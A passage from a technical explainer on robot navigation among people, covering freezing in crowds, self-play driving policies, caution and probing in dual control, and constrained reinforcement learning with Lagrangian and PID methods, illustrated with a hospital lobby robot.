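Their method, Frozone, steers the robot away from places where it might get stuck. It forecasts where approaching pedestrians will shortly be and draws a zone around those positions. If the robot is heading into the zone, Frozone turns it by the smallest angle that avoids the zone or sends it behind the nearest person. With Frozone added, the same policy never froze in the head-on tests. In a corridor with 15 pedestrians, the share of attempts that reached the goal without a collision rose from 10 to 60 per cent. When the robot had to pass five people close together, the share stayed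 at 60 per cent.

Frozone does not assume that people will make way, so it avoids the main danger of a joint forecast. But it works only if the robot has somewhere else to go. When the crowd is denser than one person per square metre, Frozone returns control to the learned policy. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot eliminate freezing without human cooperation.

### When the others are learning too

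If several robots learn in the same place, each one's surroundings change as the others improve. Suppose two delivery robots meet at a doorway wide enough for one. A robot gains 10 points if it goes first, 8 if it goes second and nothing if both wait. If both go, they collide and each loses 100. When the other robot goes with probability g, going is worth 10 − 110·g on average and waiting is worth 8·g. Going is therefore better only if

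g < 10/118, or about 8.5 per cent

Early in training, a robot that moves at random goes ahead often enough that its partner learns to wait. If both learn to wait, neither gets through.

Experience with earlier partners can also make a robot too bold. Suppose a robot has learned that others go only 1 per cent of the time, so it expects to gain 8.9 points by going. If the others now go 20 per cent of the time, it loses 12 points on average instead. Its estimate may be based on thousands of encounters, but the other robots no longer behave as they did then.

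The two robots could also settle into a balance in which each has an 8.5 per cent chance of going. If they choose again every second, the standoff lasts about 6 seconds on average and ends in a collision 4 per cent of the time. With a collision penalty of 1,000, each has only a 1 per cent chance of going, so the standoff lasts about 51 seconds on average and ends in a collision 0.5 per cent of the time. A right-of-way rule would remove both the delay and the collisions if both robots followed it.

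### Learning to drive among copies

*Self-play* trains a policy among copies of itself, so the policy also serves as the model of the other agents. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a driving policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. Their simulator, Gigaflow, put up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians in each world, all controlled by the same neural network.

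Each copy gets its own random set of reward weights, including the weight on avoiding collisions, so that the copies behave differently. An agent has access only to its own weights. Some agents drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights and a few drive against the traffic, so the policy cannot learn to rely on other drivers being careful. The variety may also help to end standoffs, because a driver with a lower collision penalty has less reason to wait.

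Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy at several stages of training on a road where an obstruction forced several lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only cars on the right got past the obstruction. Cars from the far left sometimes got through after 10 billion steps, and every car got through reliably after 100 billion. Collision counts alone would not have shown most of this improvement.

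The finished policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation, but all the other drivers were copies of it, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had set every copy's reward weights to put safety first. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how the policy would drive among people.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tested the policy on three benchmarks without further training. On Waymax, which uses recorded real traffic scenes, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios, and they judged only five of these avoidable. A program moved the other vehicles along routes that human drivers had taken, and these vehicles could not respond to the policy as the drivers would have, though the researchers describe this as driving among human traffic. In CARLA, a driving simulator with rule-based traffic, a third of all infractions were gridlocks, which they blame on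 the simulator's traffic. They acknowledge that their work took place entirely in simulation.

### What a partial reproduction found

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar but much smaller policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they eventually want to use one on a real car. On the CARLA benchmark Longest6, their better policy hit other vehicles about as often as the Gigaflow policy (rates of 0.10 and 0.08), but its rate of getting blocked was 0.40, compared with zero for Gigaflow. Timeouts were rare for both.

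In some cases of blocking, the car pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it. The car and the oncoming vehicle both braked, and neither did anything to resolve the standoff. In other cases, the car stopped halfway round a tight bend with room to continue, probably because the policy had not been trained on such bends. Sisask and colleagues ran these tests with the collision penalty at the highest value used in training, but did not test whether a lower one would have reduced the blocking.

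During training, each driver had a random penalty weight between 0 and 1. Drivers with weights below 0.1 were involved in 49 per cent of collisions, although only about 19 per cent of random pairs would include such a driver. When one driver had such a low weight, a higher weight for the other did little to prevent collisions.

The policy also learned its own rules about who goes first. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. When copies of the policy drove both cars, they never collided, but the main-road car gave way in 59 per cent of the encounters. Hiding the line changed who yielded in only one encounter. This convention works among copies, but a human driver on the main road would expect the side-road car to wait, and the policy might pull out in front of them.

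### Adding human behaviour to self-play

*SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads. Its method rewards a policy for driving like a large model of human behaviour. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) notes that anchoring all agents to one reference policy in this way also reduces the problem of partners changing their behaviour during training.

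A little human data can help when training is otherwise limited. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 100 road maps without human data collided in 34.6 per cent of tests with program-controlled traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data reduced the rate to 22.4 per cent, while adding three hours reduced it only to 25.5 per cent. Training on 10,000 maps without human data reduced it to 9.0 per cent, so more varied roads had a larger effect than human data.

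Self-play may model pedestrians less accurately than it models drivers. *SHRED* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's pedestrians use the same equations of motion as its cars and choose their destinations in the same way. The SHRED method instead gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians separate equations, rewards and goals. The equations of motion matter for a lobby robot because a simulated pedestrian that steers like a car cannot step sideways to let the robot past.

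## How caution slows the learning that would end it

A robot trained in simulation, or among copies of itself, still has gaps in its knowledge when it enters a real lobby. It can fill some of them by watching, but it has to act to fill others. If it acts cautiously because it is uncertain, it may learn too little to become more certain, so it stays cautious. Control theorists have studied this loop since 1960, mostly in systems much simpler than a crowd, where they can calculate how strong the effect is.

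### Acting to steer and acting to learn

The control theorist Alexander Feldbaum introduced *dual control*, the problem of controlling a system while still learning how it responds, in 1960. Each action changes both the system and what the controller will know afterwards. Jacobs and Patchell (1972), in *Caution and probing in stochastic control*, concluded that a control law may need terms for both effects, which they called caution and probing. Caution means acting less strongly because the controller's estimates may be wrong, while probing means acting partly to improve those estimates, even though this makes immediate performance worse. A driver on an icy road does both by driving slowly and tapping the brakes on a clear stretch to find out how slippery the road is.

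Feldbaum showed that a controller could in principle find the best balance by working backwards from the last step. Bugeja, Fabri and Camilleri explain in *Dual Adaptive Dynamic Control of Mobile Robots using Neural Networks* that this calculation is impossible in almost all practical cases, because it has to cover everything the controller might come to know. For a network with 27 unknown parameters, enough for a simple wheeled robot, the controller has to track 27 estimates and 378 variances and covariances. Practical controllers therefore approximate, and many leave out probing.

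### A motor with an unknown response

Suppose an engineer fits a new motor to a robot, which does not know how strongly, or even in which direction, the motor will respond. The robot sends a command u and measures the resulting speed,

y = b·u + noise

The noise has a variance of 1 and the target speed is 1. The robot's estimate of b is 1, and the variance of that estimate, P, is 4. If b now stands for the estimate, the average squared error from a command u is

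(b·u − 1)² + P·u² + 1

The first term is zero when u = 1/b, the command that would be right if the estimate were exact. The second grows with the command, because a stronger command magnifies any error in the estimate. The sum is lowest at

u = b/(b² + P)

The cautious command here is 0.2. After the robot measures the speed, the variance of its estimate falls from P to P/(1 + P·u²), where u is the command, so the robot learns more from stronger commands.

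| Command | Average squared error on this step | P after this step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (do nothing) | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.2 (cautious) | 1.80 | 3.45 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 1 (ignore the uncertainty) | 5.00 | 0.80 |

The cautious command has the lowest error on this step, but it is only slightly better than doing nothing, and the robot learns little from it. A command of 1 removes almost six times as much variance but has a much larger error. A command of 0.5 halves P, and its error is only 0.45 higher than the cautious command's.

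Whether that extra error is worthwhile depends on how long the robot will use what it learns. If the estimate stays at 1 and the robot acts cautiously after the first step, starting with 0.5 makes up for the extra error within four further steps, while starting with 1 takes about ten. A robot with only one step left should not probe.

The purely cautious robot also learns if the motor does not change, though its caution delays the learning. After ten steps, P has fallen to about 0.56 and the command has risen to 0.64.

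### When the controller turns itself off

A motor's response can change as it warms up or wears. If b drifts at random, each step adds variance to the estimate. At P = 4 the cautious controller removes 0.55 of variance per step, so a drift that adds 0.55 per step cancels everything it learns. The controller keeps sending a command of about 0.2, and P stays near 4. A controller that always sent a command of 1 would bring P down to about 1.1 under the same drift.

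Faster drift makes the cautious controller more uncertain, so its commands get smaller. With a drift of 0.8 per step, P climbs to about 12 and the command falls below 0.08, if the estimate stays at 1. With a drift of 1 or more, P grows without limit and the command shrinks towards zero, because the controller can never remove a full unit of variance in one step. Control theorists call this *turn-off*, as in Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971).

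Turn-off can begin under much slower drift if the estimate of b is small. With an estimate of 0.1 and P still at 4, the cautious command is only 0.025 and lowers the variance by about 0.01. Ritschel (2026), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a university lecture, notes that turn-off usually occurs when b or the control signal is small. He concludes that cautious controllers suit systems that hardly change, but not time-varying systems in general. People's habits in a lobby vary, for example when visiting hours change or when regular visitors get used to the robot.

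Turn-off also occurs in more realistic models. In *Dual adaptive control*, Mookerjee (1988) compared controllers on a simplified model of helicopter vibration. The cautious controller turned off in many cases, while one that also probed avoided both turn-off and the slow learning that came with caution.

### How much probing adds

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, split the cost of an action into three parts. The first part ignores uncertainty. The caution part covers uncertainty that the action can magnify but not reduce, and the probing part covers uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes later decisions. In one example, a stronger first action increased the caution part and reduced the probing part. Their controller chose the action with the lowest total cost.

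They compared the controller with four others on a system that ran for only two steps. A known force pushed the system away from zero, and each controller had to hold it near zero even though the strength of its actions' effect was unknown. They ran seven versions of the problem, with 10,000 simulations for each controller's first action.

In one version, the controller's best estimate was that its actions had no effect. Bar-Shalom and Tse's controller applied a first action of 2.40, learned from the result and had an average cost of 18.70. The other four controllers, including two designed to learn, did nothing on the first step and had an average cost of 24.10. The best possible first action, 1.67, would have reduced the cost to 17.60. The motor formula also gives a command of zero when b is zero, whatever the value of P, so a purely cautious controller would never discover that its motor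 works.

Caution mattered more in five of the remaining six versions, where the best first action was weaker than the one chosen by the controller that ignored uncertainty. In one of these, ignoring uncertainty gave a loss of 17.18, compared with 12.53 for a controller that allowed for uncertainty without planning to reduce it. The lowest possible loss was 12.50, so probing could have improved on the second controller by only about 0.03.

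The sixth case did not penalise the system's position after the first step, which left the controller freer to experiment. The best first action was 0.85, more than twice the 0.34 chosen by the controller that ignored uncertainty. Bar-Shalom and Tse's controller chose 0.08 and did no better than the others, so an approximate calculation of the value of probing can also be wrong. The problem also had only two steps, which left only one later decision to benefit from what the controller learned.

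*A Novel Dual Adaptive Neuro-Controller Based on the Unscented Transform* (Bugeja and Fabri, 2009) reports a longer comparison on a simulated two-wheeled robot. The robot had to follow a moving target for a minute, and its controller was not given the robot's mass, friction or motor response. Bugeja and Fabri tested three types of controller with an older and a newer method of estimating these values, in 100 trials with different loads and floor friction.

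| Controller | Mean tracking error, older estimator | Mean tracking error, newer estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 192 | 140 |
| Cautious | 67 | 48 |
| Cautious and probing | 61 | 47 |

A controller with perfect knowledge of the robot scored 39. Caution therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and probing added 9 per cent with the older estimator and 2 per cent with the newer one. With the older estimator, probing also cut the variance of the results by about four-fifths.

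Probing could add little in this experiment. The target kept moving at up to about 1 metre per second, so even a cautious robot had to move, and it learned about its motors by doing so. The robot's mass and friction also stayed the same throughout each trial, and Ritschel considers cautious controllers useful under those conditions. There were no obstacles, so a cautious robot could not avoid the task by stopping, as a lobby robot can.

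### When a bad start goes uncorrected

Caution can also stop a robot from learning, because it determines which options the robot tries again. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*, after the cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. They studied people and organisations, but the effect applies to any learner that repeats what has gone well.

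Suppose 100 lobby robots each try a short cut past the lifts twice, and someone blocks the way on 20 per cent of crossings. After two crossings, a robot gives up the short cut if it was blocked on either. On average, 64 robots have two clear crossings, keep using the short cut and eventually learn that the true figure is 20 per cent. The other 36 stop using it, 32 of them with an estimate of 50 per cent and 4 with an estimate of 100 per cent. The average estimate is then about 33 per cent, although every robot has calculated its own correctly. Robots that underestimate the risk at first correct their estimates because they keep using the short cut, but those that overestimate it stop collecting the data that would correct theirs.

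*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that this can happen even if a robot only tries an option less often, without avoiding it completely. In the paper's example, an option's payoffs have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average is positive but only once more if it is negative. An initial average of +1 shrinks to +0.17 on average, because ten new results dilute it, while an initial average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67. Over all learners, the mean final average is −0.14, and 59 per cent of them end with a negative average.

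Careful statistics do not completely remove the problem. Denrell also considered *Bayesian* learners, who start with a realistic range of possible values and weigh each result correctly. When results and possible values both follow bell curves, these learners' beliefs are right on average, but most of them still underestimate the option if they sample it more after a good start. High estimates from a minority balance out the low ones.

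Retrying an option more often after a bad start would reduce the bias. By Denrell's formula, trying a disappointing option five more times instead of once cuts it from −0.14 to −0.03. Denrell and March point out that such a learner also persists longer with options that really are bad. For the short cut, a few wasted minutes may be acceptable. If the bad results were collisions with patients, the robot would have to collect the extra data in some safer way.

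The hot stove effect starts with a mistaken estimate, while turn-off can occur even when the estimate is right, because the controller responds to the estimate's variance. A cautious robot can suffer from both. If it hits a trolley early on, it may rate that corridor as dangerous and uncertain, then drive through it so rarely and slowly that neither judgement changes. This may also be why Kahn and colleagues' real drone ended up slower with the uncertainty term.

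### Placing a value on information

Since the exact balance is usually impossible to compute, designers add probing to a controller in simpler ways. According to Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, many approximations start from a cautious controller and add a term that reflects the quality of its estimates. Ritschel describes a version with an adjustable weight, ρ, which for the motor gives the command

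u = b/(b² − ρ·P)

When ρ is −1, the command is the cautious one, 0.2. It rises to 0.5 at −0.25 and to 1 at 0, as if the robot had no uncertainty. When ρ is positive, the robot acts more strongly than its estimate calls for, purely to learn. As ρ approaches 0.25, the command grows without bound because the value placed on information outweighs any error the command could cause. A robot near people would need a separate limit on its actions to use such a bonus safely.

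Setting a minimum action is simpler. Under a drift of 0.55, the cautious robot's P stayed near 4, but the motor robot brings P down to about 1.8 if it never sends a command weaker than 0.5. Ritschel notes that a minimum does not prevent turn-off but adds stimulation when turn-off happens. A third method adds a small test signal to the cautious command, either all the time or at chosen moments. Both methods ignore the surroundings, so a minimum speed would apply even when a child was standing in front of the robot.

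Designers can also change the value of information during training, as Lütjens and colleagues did by raising the penalty on uncertainty.

### Exploring inside a pessimistic limit

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) combines a strong incentive to explore with a separate limit on danger. The agent learns a model of how its actions change the world and estimates the model's uncertainty. Of all the versions of the model that still fit the data, it judges a policy's safety by the one in which the policy does the most harm. Among the policies that pass this test, it chooses the one likely to take it where the model is least certain. Uncertainty therefore makes a policy less likely to pass the safety test, but more likely to be chosen if it does pass.

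After a fixed number of episodes, the agent stops exploring and chooses the highest-reward policy that passes the same test. The data from exploration narrow the range of plausible models, so policies that once failed the test can later pass.

Suppose a lobby robot has a safe but slow main route and a faster corridor that it cannot yet show to be safe. To learn enough about the corridor, it would have to drive slowly to the entrance and look in, which brings less reward than another delivery by the main route. If the robot always chose the safe policy with the highest reward, it would never make the trip. Safe methods that pursue only reward can therefore stay with a poor policy, As and colleagues argue, because the best policy may be one that the agent cannot initially show to be safe.

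The method needs to start with at least one policy known to be safe, perhaps from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. Its safety proof also assumes that the world responds smoothly to the agent's actions and that the model's uncertainty estimates are realistic. Under these assumptions, the expected total penalty per episode stays below a limit with high probability. If each collision adds a penalty of 1 and the limit is 0.01, the agent may still average one collision every 100 episodes.

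As and colleagues proved this for an idealised version of the method. They also report that a practical version, which learned from camera images on simulated benchmarks, violated the safety limit significantly less often and did well on tasks that are hard to explore. This version relies on neural networks' uncertainty estimates. If these are too low in unfamiliar situations, as Berger and colleagues found they can be, the pessimistic test will be too lenient.

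The exploration stage also takes time that the robot could have spent on deliveries. Ending it too early may leave the faster corridor off limits, but if it runs too long, the robot keeps visiting places irrelevant to its job, because during this stage it seeks information about any part of its surroundings.

### Small movements that reveal intentions

A robot can sometimes learn what a person will do by making a small movement and watching the response. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues had an autonomous car plan such actions, such as nudging towards a human driver's lane to test that person's driving style. They found that this approach significantly outperformed passive observation, both in simulation and in a user study.

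A robot may learn nothing by only watching if different people behave alike until it comes closer. Suppose half the people walking towards the lobby robot are paying attention to it, but everyone walks in a straight line. If the robot edges forward, 80 per cent of the attentive people shift or slow down, but only 10 per cent of the inattentive ones do. One such response raises the probability that a person is attentive from 50 to 89 per cent, and a second raises it to 98.5 per cent if the responses are independent. If the person does not respond to the first movement, the probability falls to 18 per cent and the robot can stay back.

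In a later paper, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) argued that autonomous cars had traditionally treated other cars as moving obstacles and tried to stay out of their way. They called this behaviour physically safe but "defensive and opaque". Their planner accounted for how the car's actions would affect what a human driver did. At a junction, the car inched forward to find out whether it could go, or reversed to get the other car to go first. The planner's calculations produced these signals without anyone programming them.

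The inching car is testing how the other driver will respond, though it might look timid. Its low speed limits the harm if it guesses wrong, and its position shows the other driver that it is trying to go. A robot that waits motionless a few metres back is equally slow but may get no response.

These movements may make other people brake or step aside when they would rather have carried on. The robot also needs a reasonable model of how people respond. In the lobby example, if inattentive people shifted their weight as often as attentive ones, a shift would not be evidence of attention, and the robot would become more confident without reason. It must still be able to stop if the person does not respond.

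### What a robot can learn at low speed

A robot moving slowly can still learn things that do not depend on speed. A cylinder stands in the same place whether a drone flies towards it at 0.2 or 2 metres per second, so a drone that hits it slowly can still learn where its path was blocked. A slow robot also takes more pictures of each person it passes and has more time to see how they respond.

A robot that moves slowly has trouble learning how well it brakes. Suppose it slows by 1 metre per second every second when it brakes, and measures its stopping distance with an error of 2 centimetres. From 0.2 metres per second it stops in 2 centimetres, so the error is as large as the distance. From 1 metre per second it stops in 50 centimetres, and the error is 4 per cent of the distance. The robot would need to average 625 slow stops to estimate its braking as precisely as it can from one fast stop.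 Even then, it would be assuming that its wheels grip equally well at both speeds, which it cannot test by stopping only from the lower one.

A robot that always stays 2 metres from people gets no data on whether they make room for it at 1 metre. It can learn this by approaching slowly, but people who calmly step round a slow robot may freeze in front of a fast one. Further slow approaches would make the robot more certain of how people react at low speed, but would give it no data on how they react at high speed.

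Designers can often collect the missing data with less danger by testing braking and people's reactions separately. The robot can test its braking at speed in an empty lobby at night. Engineers can start testing how people react to a closer approach at low speed. To learn how people react to a fast robot, they could begin with a few informed volunteers and plenty of stopping space before the robot tries that speed among patients.

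## Limiting collisions by constraint instead of by fixed penalty

Even a careful test with volunteers carries some risk of a collision, and a designer has to decide how much risk to accept. A fixed penalty controls that risk only indirectly, because the collision rate also depends on the robot's other rewards and on how well it drives. *Constrained reinforcement learning* lets the designer limit the collision rate directly.

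The agent receives a reward for doing its task and, separately, a cost for each hazardous event. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, define the problem as finding the policy π with

the highest J(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected return, J_C(π) is the expected total cost and d is the limit. Hospital managers can judge a limit of one collision per 100 crossings more easily than a penalty of 500 points.

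### A limit instead of a price

The earlier speed calculation shows how the two approaches differ. A robot that lost 8,000 points for a crash did best by crossing the lobby at 0.5 metres per second, a speed at which it crashed on 0.25 per cent of crossings. Its risk grew with the square of its speed. Limiting crashes to 0.25 per cent of crossings would produce the same speed. Suppose that better sensors then cut the risk at every speed to a quarter of what it was.

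| | Speed | Crossing time | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old sensors, either approach | 0.5 m/s | 40 s | 0.25% |
| New sensors, fixed loss of 8,000 points | 0.79 m/s | 25 s | 0.16% |
| New sensors, limit of 0.25% | 1 m/s | 20 s | 0.25% |

With a collision limit, the robot uses the whole improvement to go faster, because it gains nothing by being safer than the limit requires. With a fixed penalty, it becomes both faster and safer. A designer who uses a limit has to lower it to get some of the extra safety.

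A limit also does not need to change when the designer rescales the rewards. As Stooke and colleagues point out, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy within the limit unchanged. A fixed penalty would have to grow tenfold to have the same effect.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The most common way to enforce a limit is the *Lagrangian method*. The agent maximises J(π) − λ·J_C(π), so the *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, acts as a collision penalty. At each update, the training program measures the average cost and changes λ to

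λ + K·(J_C − d), or zero if the result is negative

where K is a step size. The penalty rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

A constraint can get a robot moving when a fixed penalty would leave it standing still. In the earlier example, a beginner that crashed on 30 per cent of its attempts learned to stand still under a penalty of 1,000. Under a constraint, a robot that stands still has no collisions, so its collision count is below the limit and λ falls at every update. With a reward of 10 for arriving, moving is worthwhile for that beginner once λ drops below 23. The robot must still set off occasionally to discover this.

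A designer might set the limit to zero because no collision with a patient is acceptable. But the penalty weight λ falls only when the cost is below the limit, and the cost can never be below zero, so λ rises after every collision and never falls.

### Why the penalty outlasts the danger

For example, suppose the cost limit is 25, the step size is 0.05 and the multiplier λ starts at zero. While the robot's average cost is 60, each update adds 0.05 × 35 = 1.75, so ten updates raise λ to 17.5. The robot then learns to avoid most hazards, and its cost drops to 15. Each update now subtracts only 0.5, so λ takes 35 updates to return to zero, and the robot stays cautious long after its cost has fallen below the limit. If the cost rises again as the penalty weakens, λ will fall even more slowly.

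Even if the agent stopped altogether and had no collisions, λ would fall by only 1.25 per update and take 14 updates to reach zero. A stricter limit makes λ rise even faster relative to how fast it falls. If the limit is 0.01 collisions per crossing, one update at a collision rate of 30 per cent adds 29 times as much to λ as a collision-free update removes.

A high multiplier also interferes with learning the task. Stooke and colleagues divide the whole objective by 1 + λ to keep the updates from becoming too large, so at a λ of 17.5 the reward has only about 5 per cent of the weight in each update and the cost has the rest.

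The delay can make the cost swing back and forth. Because λ rises until the cost is back at the limit, λ is highest when the cost has become acceptable. The strong penalty then pushes the cost well below the limit, λ falls too far, and the cost climbs above the limit again. Control engineers call this way of adjusting λ *integral control*, because it responds only to the running total of past errors. Stooke and colleagues found such oscillations, or an initial overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the simulated tasks they tried.

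### Responding sooner

Stooke and colleagues' remedy is *PID control*, short for proportional, integral and derivative, a standard technique in engineering. They set the multiplier to

λ = K_P × (current cost − limit) + K_I × (running total of cost − limit) + K_D × (latest rise in cost)

and replace a negative result with zero. They also keep the running total from going below zero and ignore falls in cost in the last term.

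If K_P is 0.5, K_I is 0.05 and K_D is zero in the example, the first update at a cost of 60 gives a λ of 19.25 instead of 1.75. Suppose this stronger early penalty brings the cost down to 15 after three updates instead of ten. The running total has then reached only 105, and the next update lowers it to 95. The formula now gives 0.5 × (−10) + 0.05 × 95 = −0.25, so λ drops from 22.75 to zero in one update, compared with 35 updates for the ordinary method.

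The derivative term raises the multiplier when the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit. With K_D at 1, a rise from 15 to 22 adds 7 to the multiplier. The running total is still necessary, because the other two terms are zero or negative when the cost is steady at or below the limit. Without the running total, a robot that needed some penalty to stay safe would settle at a cost above the limit.

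Stooke and colleagues tested the proportional term on four simulated tasks, with four training runs per setting. It reduced the total amount by which the cost exceeded the limit during training when K_I was below 0.1. A K_I of 0.1 controlled the cost even without the proportional term, but λ swung between extremes and the robot's return was lower. In a separate test, the derivative term removed the overshoot.

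Researchers are still working on the delay. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) make cautious corrections where the cost responds sharply to changes in the policy and stronger ones where it hardly responds. They report smaller oscillations, quicker recovery from unsafe policies and, on most of their benchmark tasks, the highest return within the limit.

### Checking the cost before each update

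The Lagrangian method corrects a violation after it has happened. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method, CPO, that tries to prevent violations. Before each update, CPO estimates how small changes to the policy would affect the return and the cost. It then chooses the change with the highest predicted return that keeps the predicted cost within the limit. It also limits how far the policy can change in one update, because the predictions are reliable only for policies similar to the current one.

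*Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) explains that CPO approximates the return and the cost by straight lines around the current policy. For example, if a robot's cost is 80 times the square of its speed, its cost at 0.5 metres per second is 20, and the straight-line approximation from that point reaches a limit of 25 at 0.5625 metres per second. The true cost at that speed is 25.3, slightly over the limit. Achiam and colleagues accordingly claim that the idealised update satisfies the constraint, but that the practical algorithm does so only approximately.

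### A constraint against two fixed penalties

*Reinforced Imitation* (Pfeiffer, Shukla and colleagues, 2018) compared CPO with fixed penalties on a wheeled robot that had to reach a target without a map. The policies were trained in simulation, with 10 points for reaching the target and smaller rewards for progress along the shortest route. CPO's limit allowed about 0.1 crashes per episode. Three of the policies first learned from the same 1,000 demonstrations by a conventional planner, then trained with different collision rules.

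| Collision rule | Success rate late in training | Crash rate late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | High | Low |
| Fixed penalty of 0.1 | Similar to the constraint | Significantly higher |
| Fixed penalty of 1.0 | Lower than with the constraint | Similar to the constraint |

The policy trained with the constraint also succeeded more often than the other two on 200 journeys through unfamiliar simulated maps. But the two fixed penalties differed by a factor of ten, and a penalty between them might have worked as well as the constraint. Pfeiffer and colleagues also had to tune the constraint, trying a range of values in a simple environment before choosing one. For policies they trained several times, their training curves show only the best run.

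The constraint made the robot too cautious early in training. The cost started far above the limit, so the policies first learned to avoid collisions and partly unlearned how to reach the target. Neither fixed penalty had this effect. One policy, trained without demonstrations and rewarded only on arrival, mostly learned to avoid collisions and seldom reached the target. With 10 demonstrations, the same kind of training produced a policy that nearly always reached it.

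Pfeiffer and colleagues then tested several of the policies on a real robot, five times each, against a conventional planner that had a map.

| Training | Average crashes per run | Distance, relative to the planner | Time, relative to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint only | 0.6 | 1.26 | 2.13 |
| 10 demonstrations, then constraint | 0.8 | 1.17 | 1.86 |
| 10 demonstrations, then constraint, reward only on arrival | 0 | 1.15 | 1.38 |
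| 1,000 demonstrations on a harder map, then constraint | 0 | 1.19 | 1.04 |

All four policies trained under the same limit, but the slowest took about twice as long as the fastest to cover a similar distance. It also crashed more often, though five runs are too few to compare crash rates reliably. Its slow pace was therefore probably a failure of learning rather than something the limit required.

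### What an average allows

A limit on expected cost still permits occasional collisions, and the robot may exceed the limit many times during training. Methods designed to prevent all violations use other tools, such as a backup policy.

An average can also hide severe crashes. Suppose the cost of a collision is the square of the impact speed. One robot bumps someone at 0.1 metres per second on every tenth crossing, while another hits someone at 1 metre per second once in 1,000 crossings. Both have an average cost of 0.001 per crossing, so a limit on the average allows either both robots or neither.

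A designer can tell the two robots apart by also limiting the average cost of the worst 1 per cent of crossings, a measure called *conditional value at risk*. This average is 0.01 for the first robot, because every crossing in its worst 1 per cent includes a gentle bump. It is 0.1 for the second, because one in ten of its worst crossings includes a crash with a cost of 1. If the designer instead gives every collision a cost of 1, the first robot looks 100 times as dangerous as the second.

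Rare collisions are also hard to measure. If the limit is one collision per 1,000 crossings and the program updates λ after every 100 crossings, a robot exactly at the limit has no collisions in about 90 per cent of the batches. In the rest, its measured rate is at least ten times the limit. The robot may then slow down after one crash and speed up after a run without any, although its true risk has not changed.

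Discounting can also weaken the limit, because a collision late in an episode then adds little to the cost. Pfeiffer and colleagues avoided this by giving the cost its own discount factor, close to 1. Stooke and colleagues did not discount the cost in their constraint.

### Measuring safety over the whole of training

Researchers usually report the final return and the final cost, which don't measure safety during learning. The *cost rate*, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps, does measure it. Stooke and colleagues instead add up how far the average cost exceeded the limit at each update, ignoring updates within the limit.

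These measures can make the same training run look very different. In the Lagrangian example, the cost was 60 for ten updates and 15 for the next 35. The final cost is well within the limit of 25. The average over all 45 updates is exactly 25, because λ returns to zero only when the updates below the limit have cancelled out those above it. Judged by the cost rate, the robot would therefore seem to have kept to its limit throughout. Stooke and colleagues' measure gives 350, which reflects the ten updates above the limit.

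None of these figures measures how severe the worst crashes were, so a designer also needs the impact speeds or the costs of the worst episodes. A robot that never moves scores perfectly on every safety measure, so a fair comparison plots return against cost for many settings of each method. The best settings form the *Pareto frontier*, where neither return nor cost can be improved without worsening the other. A better method extends the frontier, while a change that only makes the robot more cautious moves it along the existing one.

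### Safety Gym and its successors

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) expected training to move from simulators into the real world, and proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to study safe exploration. They also released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing methods. According to OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the tasks are meant to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train.

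Safety Gym had 18 main environments and 9 more for testing task performance separately from safety, according to Packt Hub. The robots range from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. In a typical task, the robot has to reach one goal after another in an open arena for 1,000 steps. It earns a small reward for moving towards each goal and a large one for reaching it. The program scatters hazards at random for each episode, often in the robot's way. Touching one adds to the cost but does not necessarily slow the robot down.

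Ray and colleagues tested ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms, their Lagrangian versions and CPO. Stooke and colleagues report that the simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better. According to Neurohive's *OpenAI Releases Safety Gym for Reinforcement Learning*, existing algorithms could easily solve the simplest tasks but not the hardest.

The limits in these tasks are loose by hospital standards. Stooke and colleagues used a limit of 25 in some experiments on the simplest task. If each step in contact with a hazard counts as 1 toward the limit, the robot may touch hazards for 25 steps, or 2.5 per cent of an episode. A lobby robot that touched people that often would be unacceptable.

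Researchers have since extended the benchmark, and some still used its tasks in 2025 and 2026. *GUARD* (2023) introduced a larger platform based partly on Safety Gym. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changed hidden properties of the simulated world, so the agent had to stay safe while working out how its surroundings responded. This is closer to the situation of a robot entering a real lobby after training in a simulator.

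### Making each update more pessimistic

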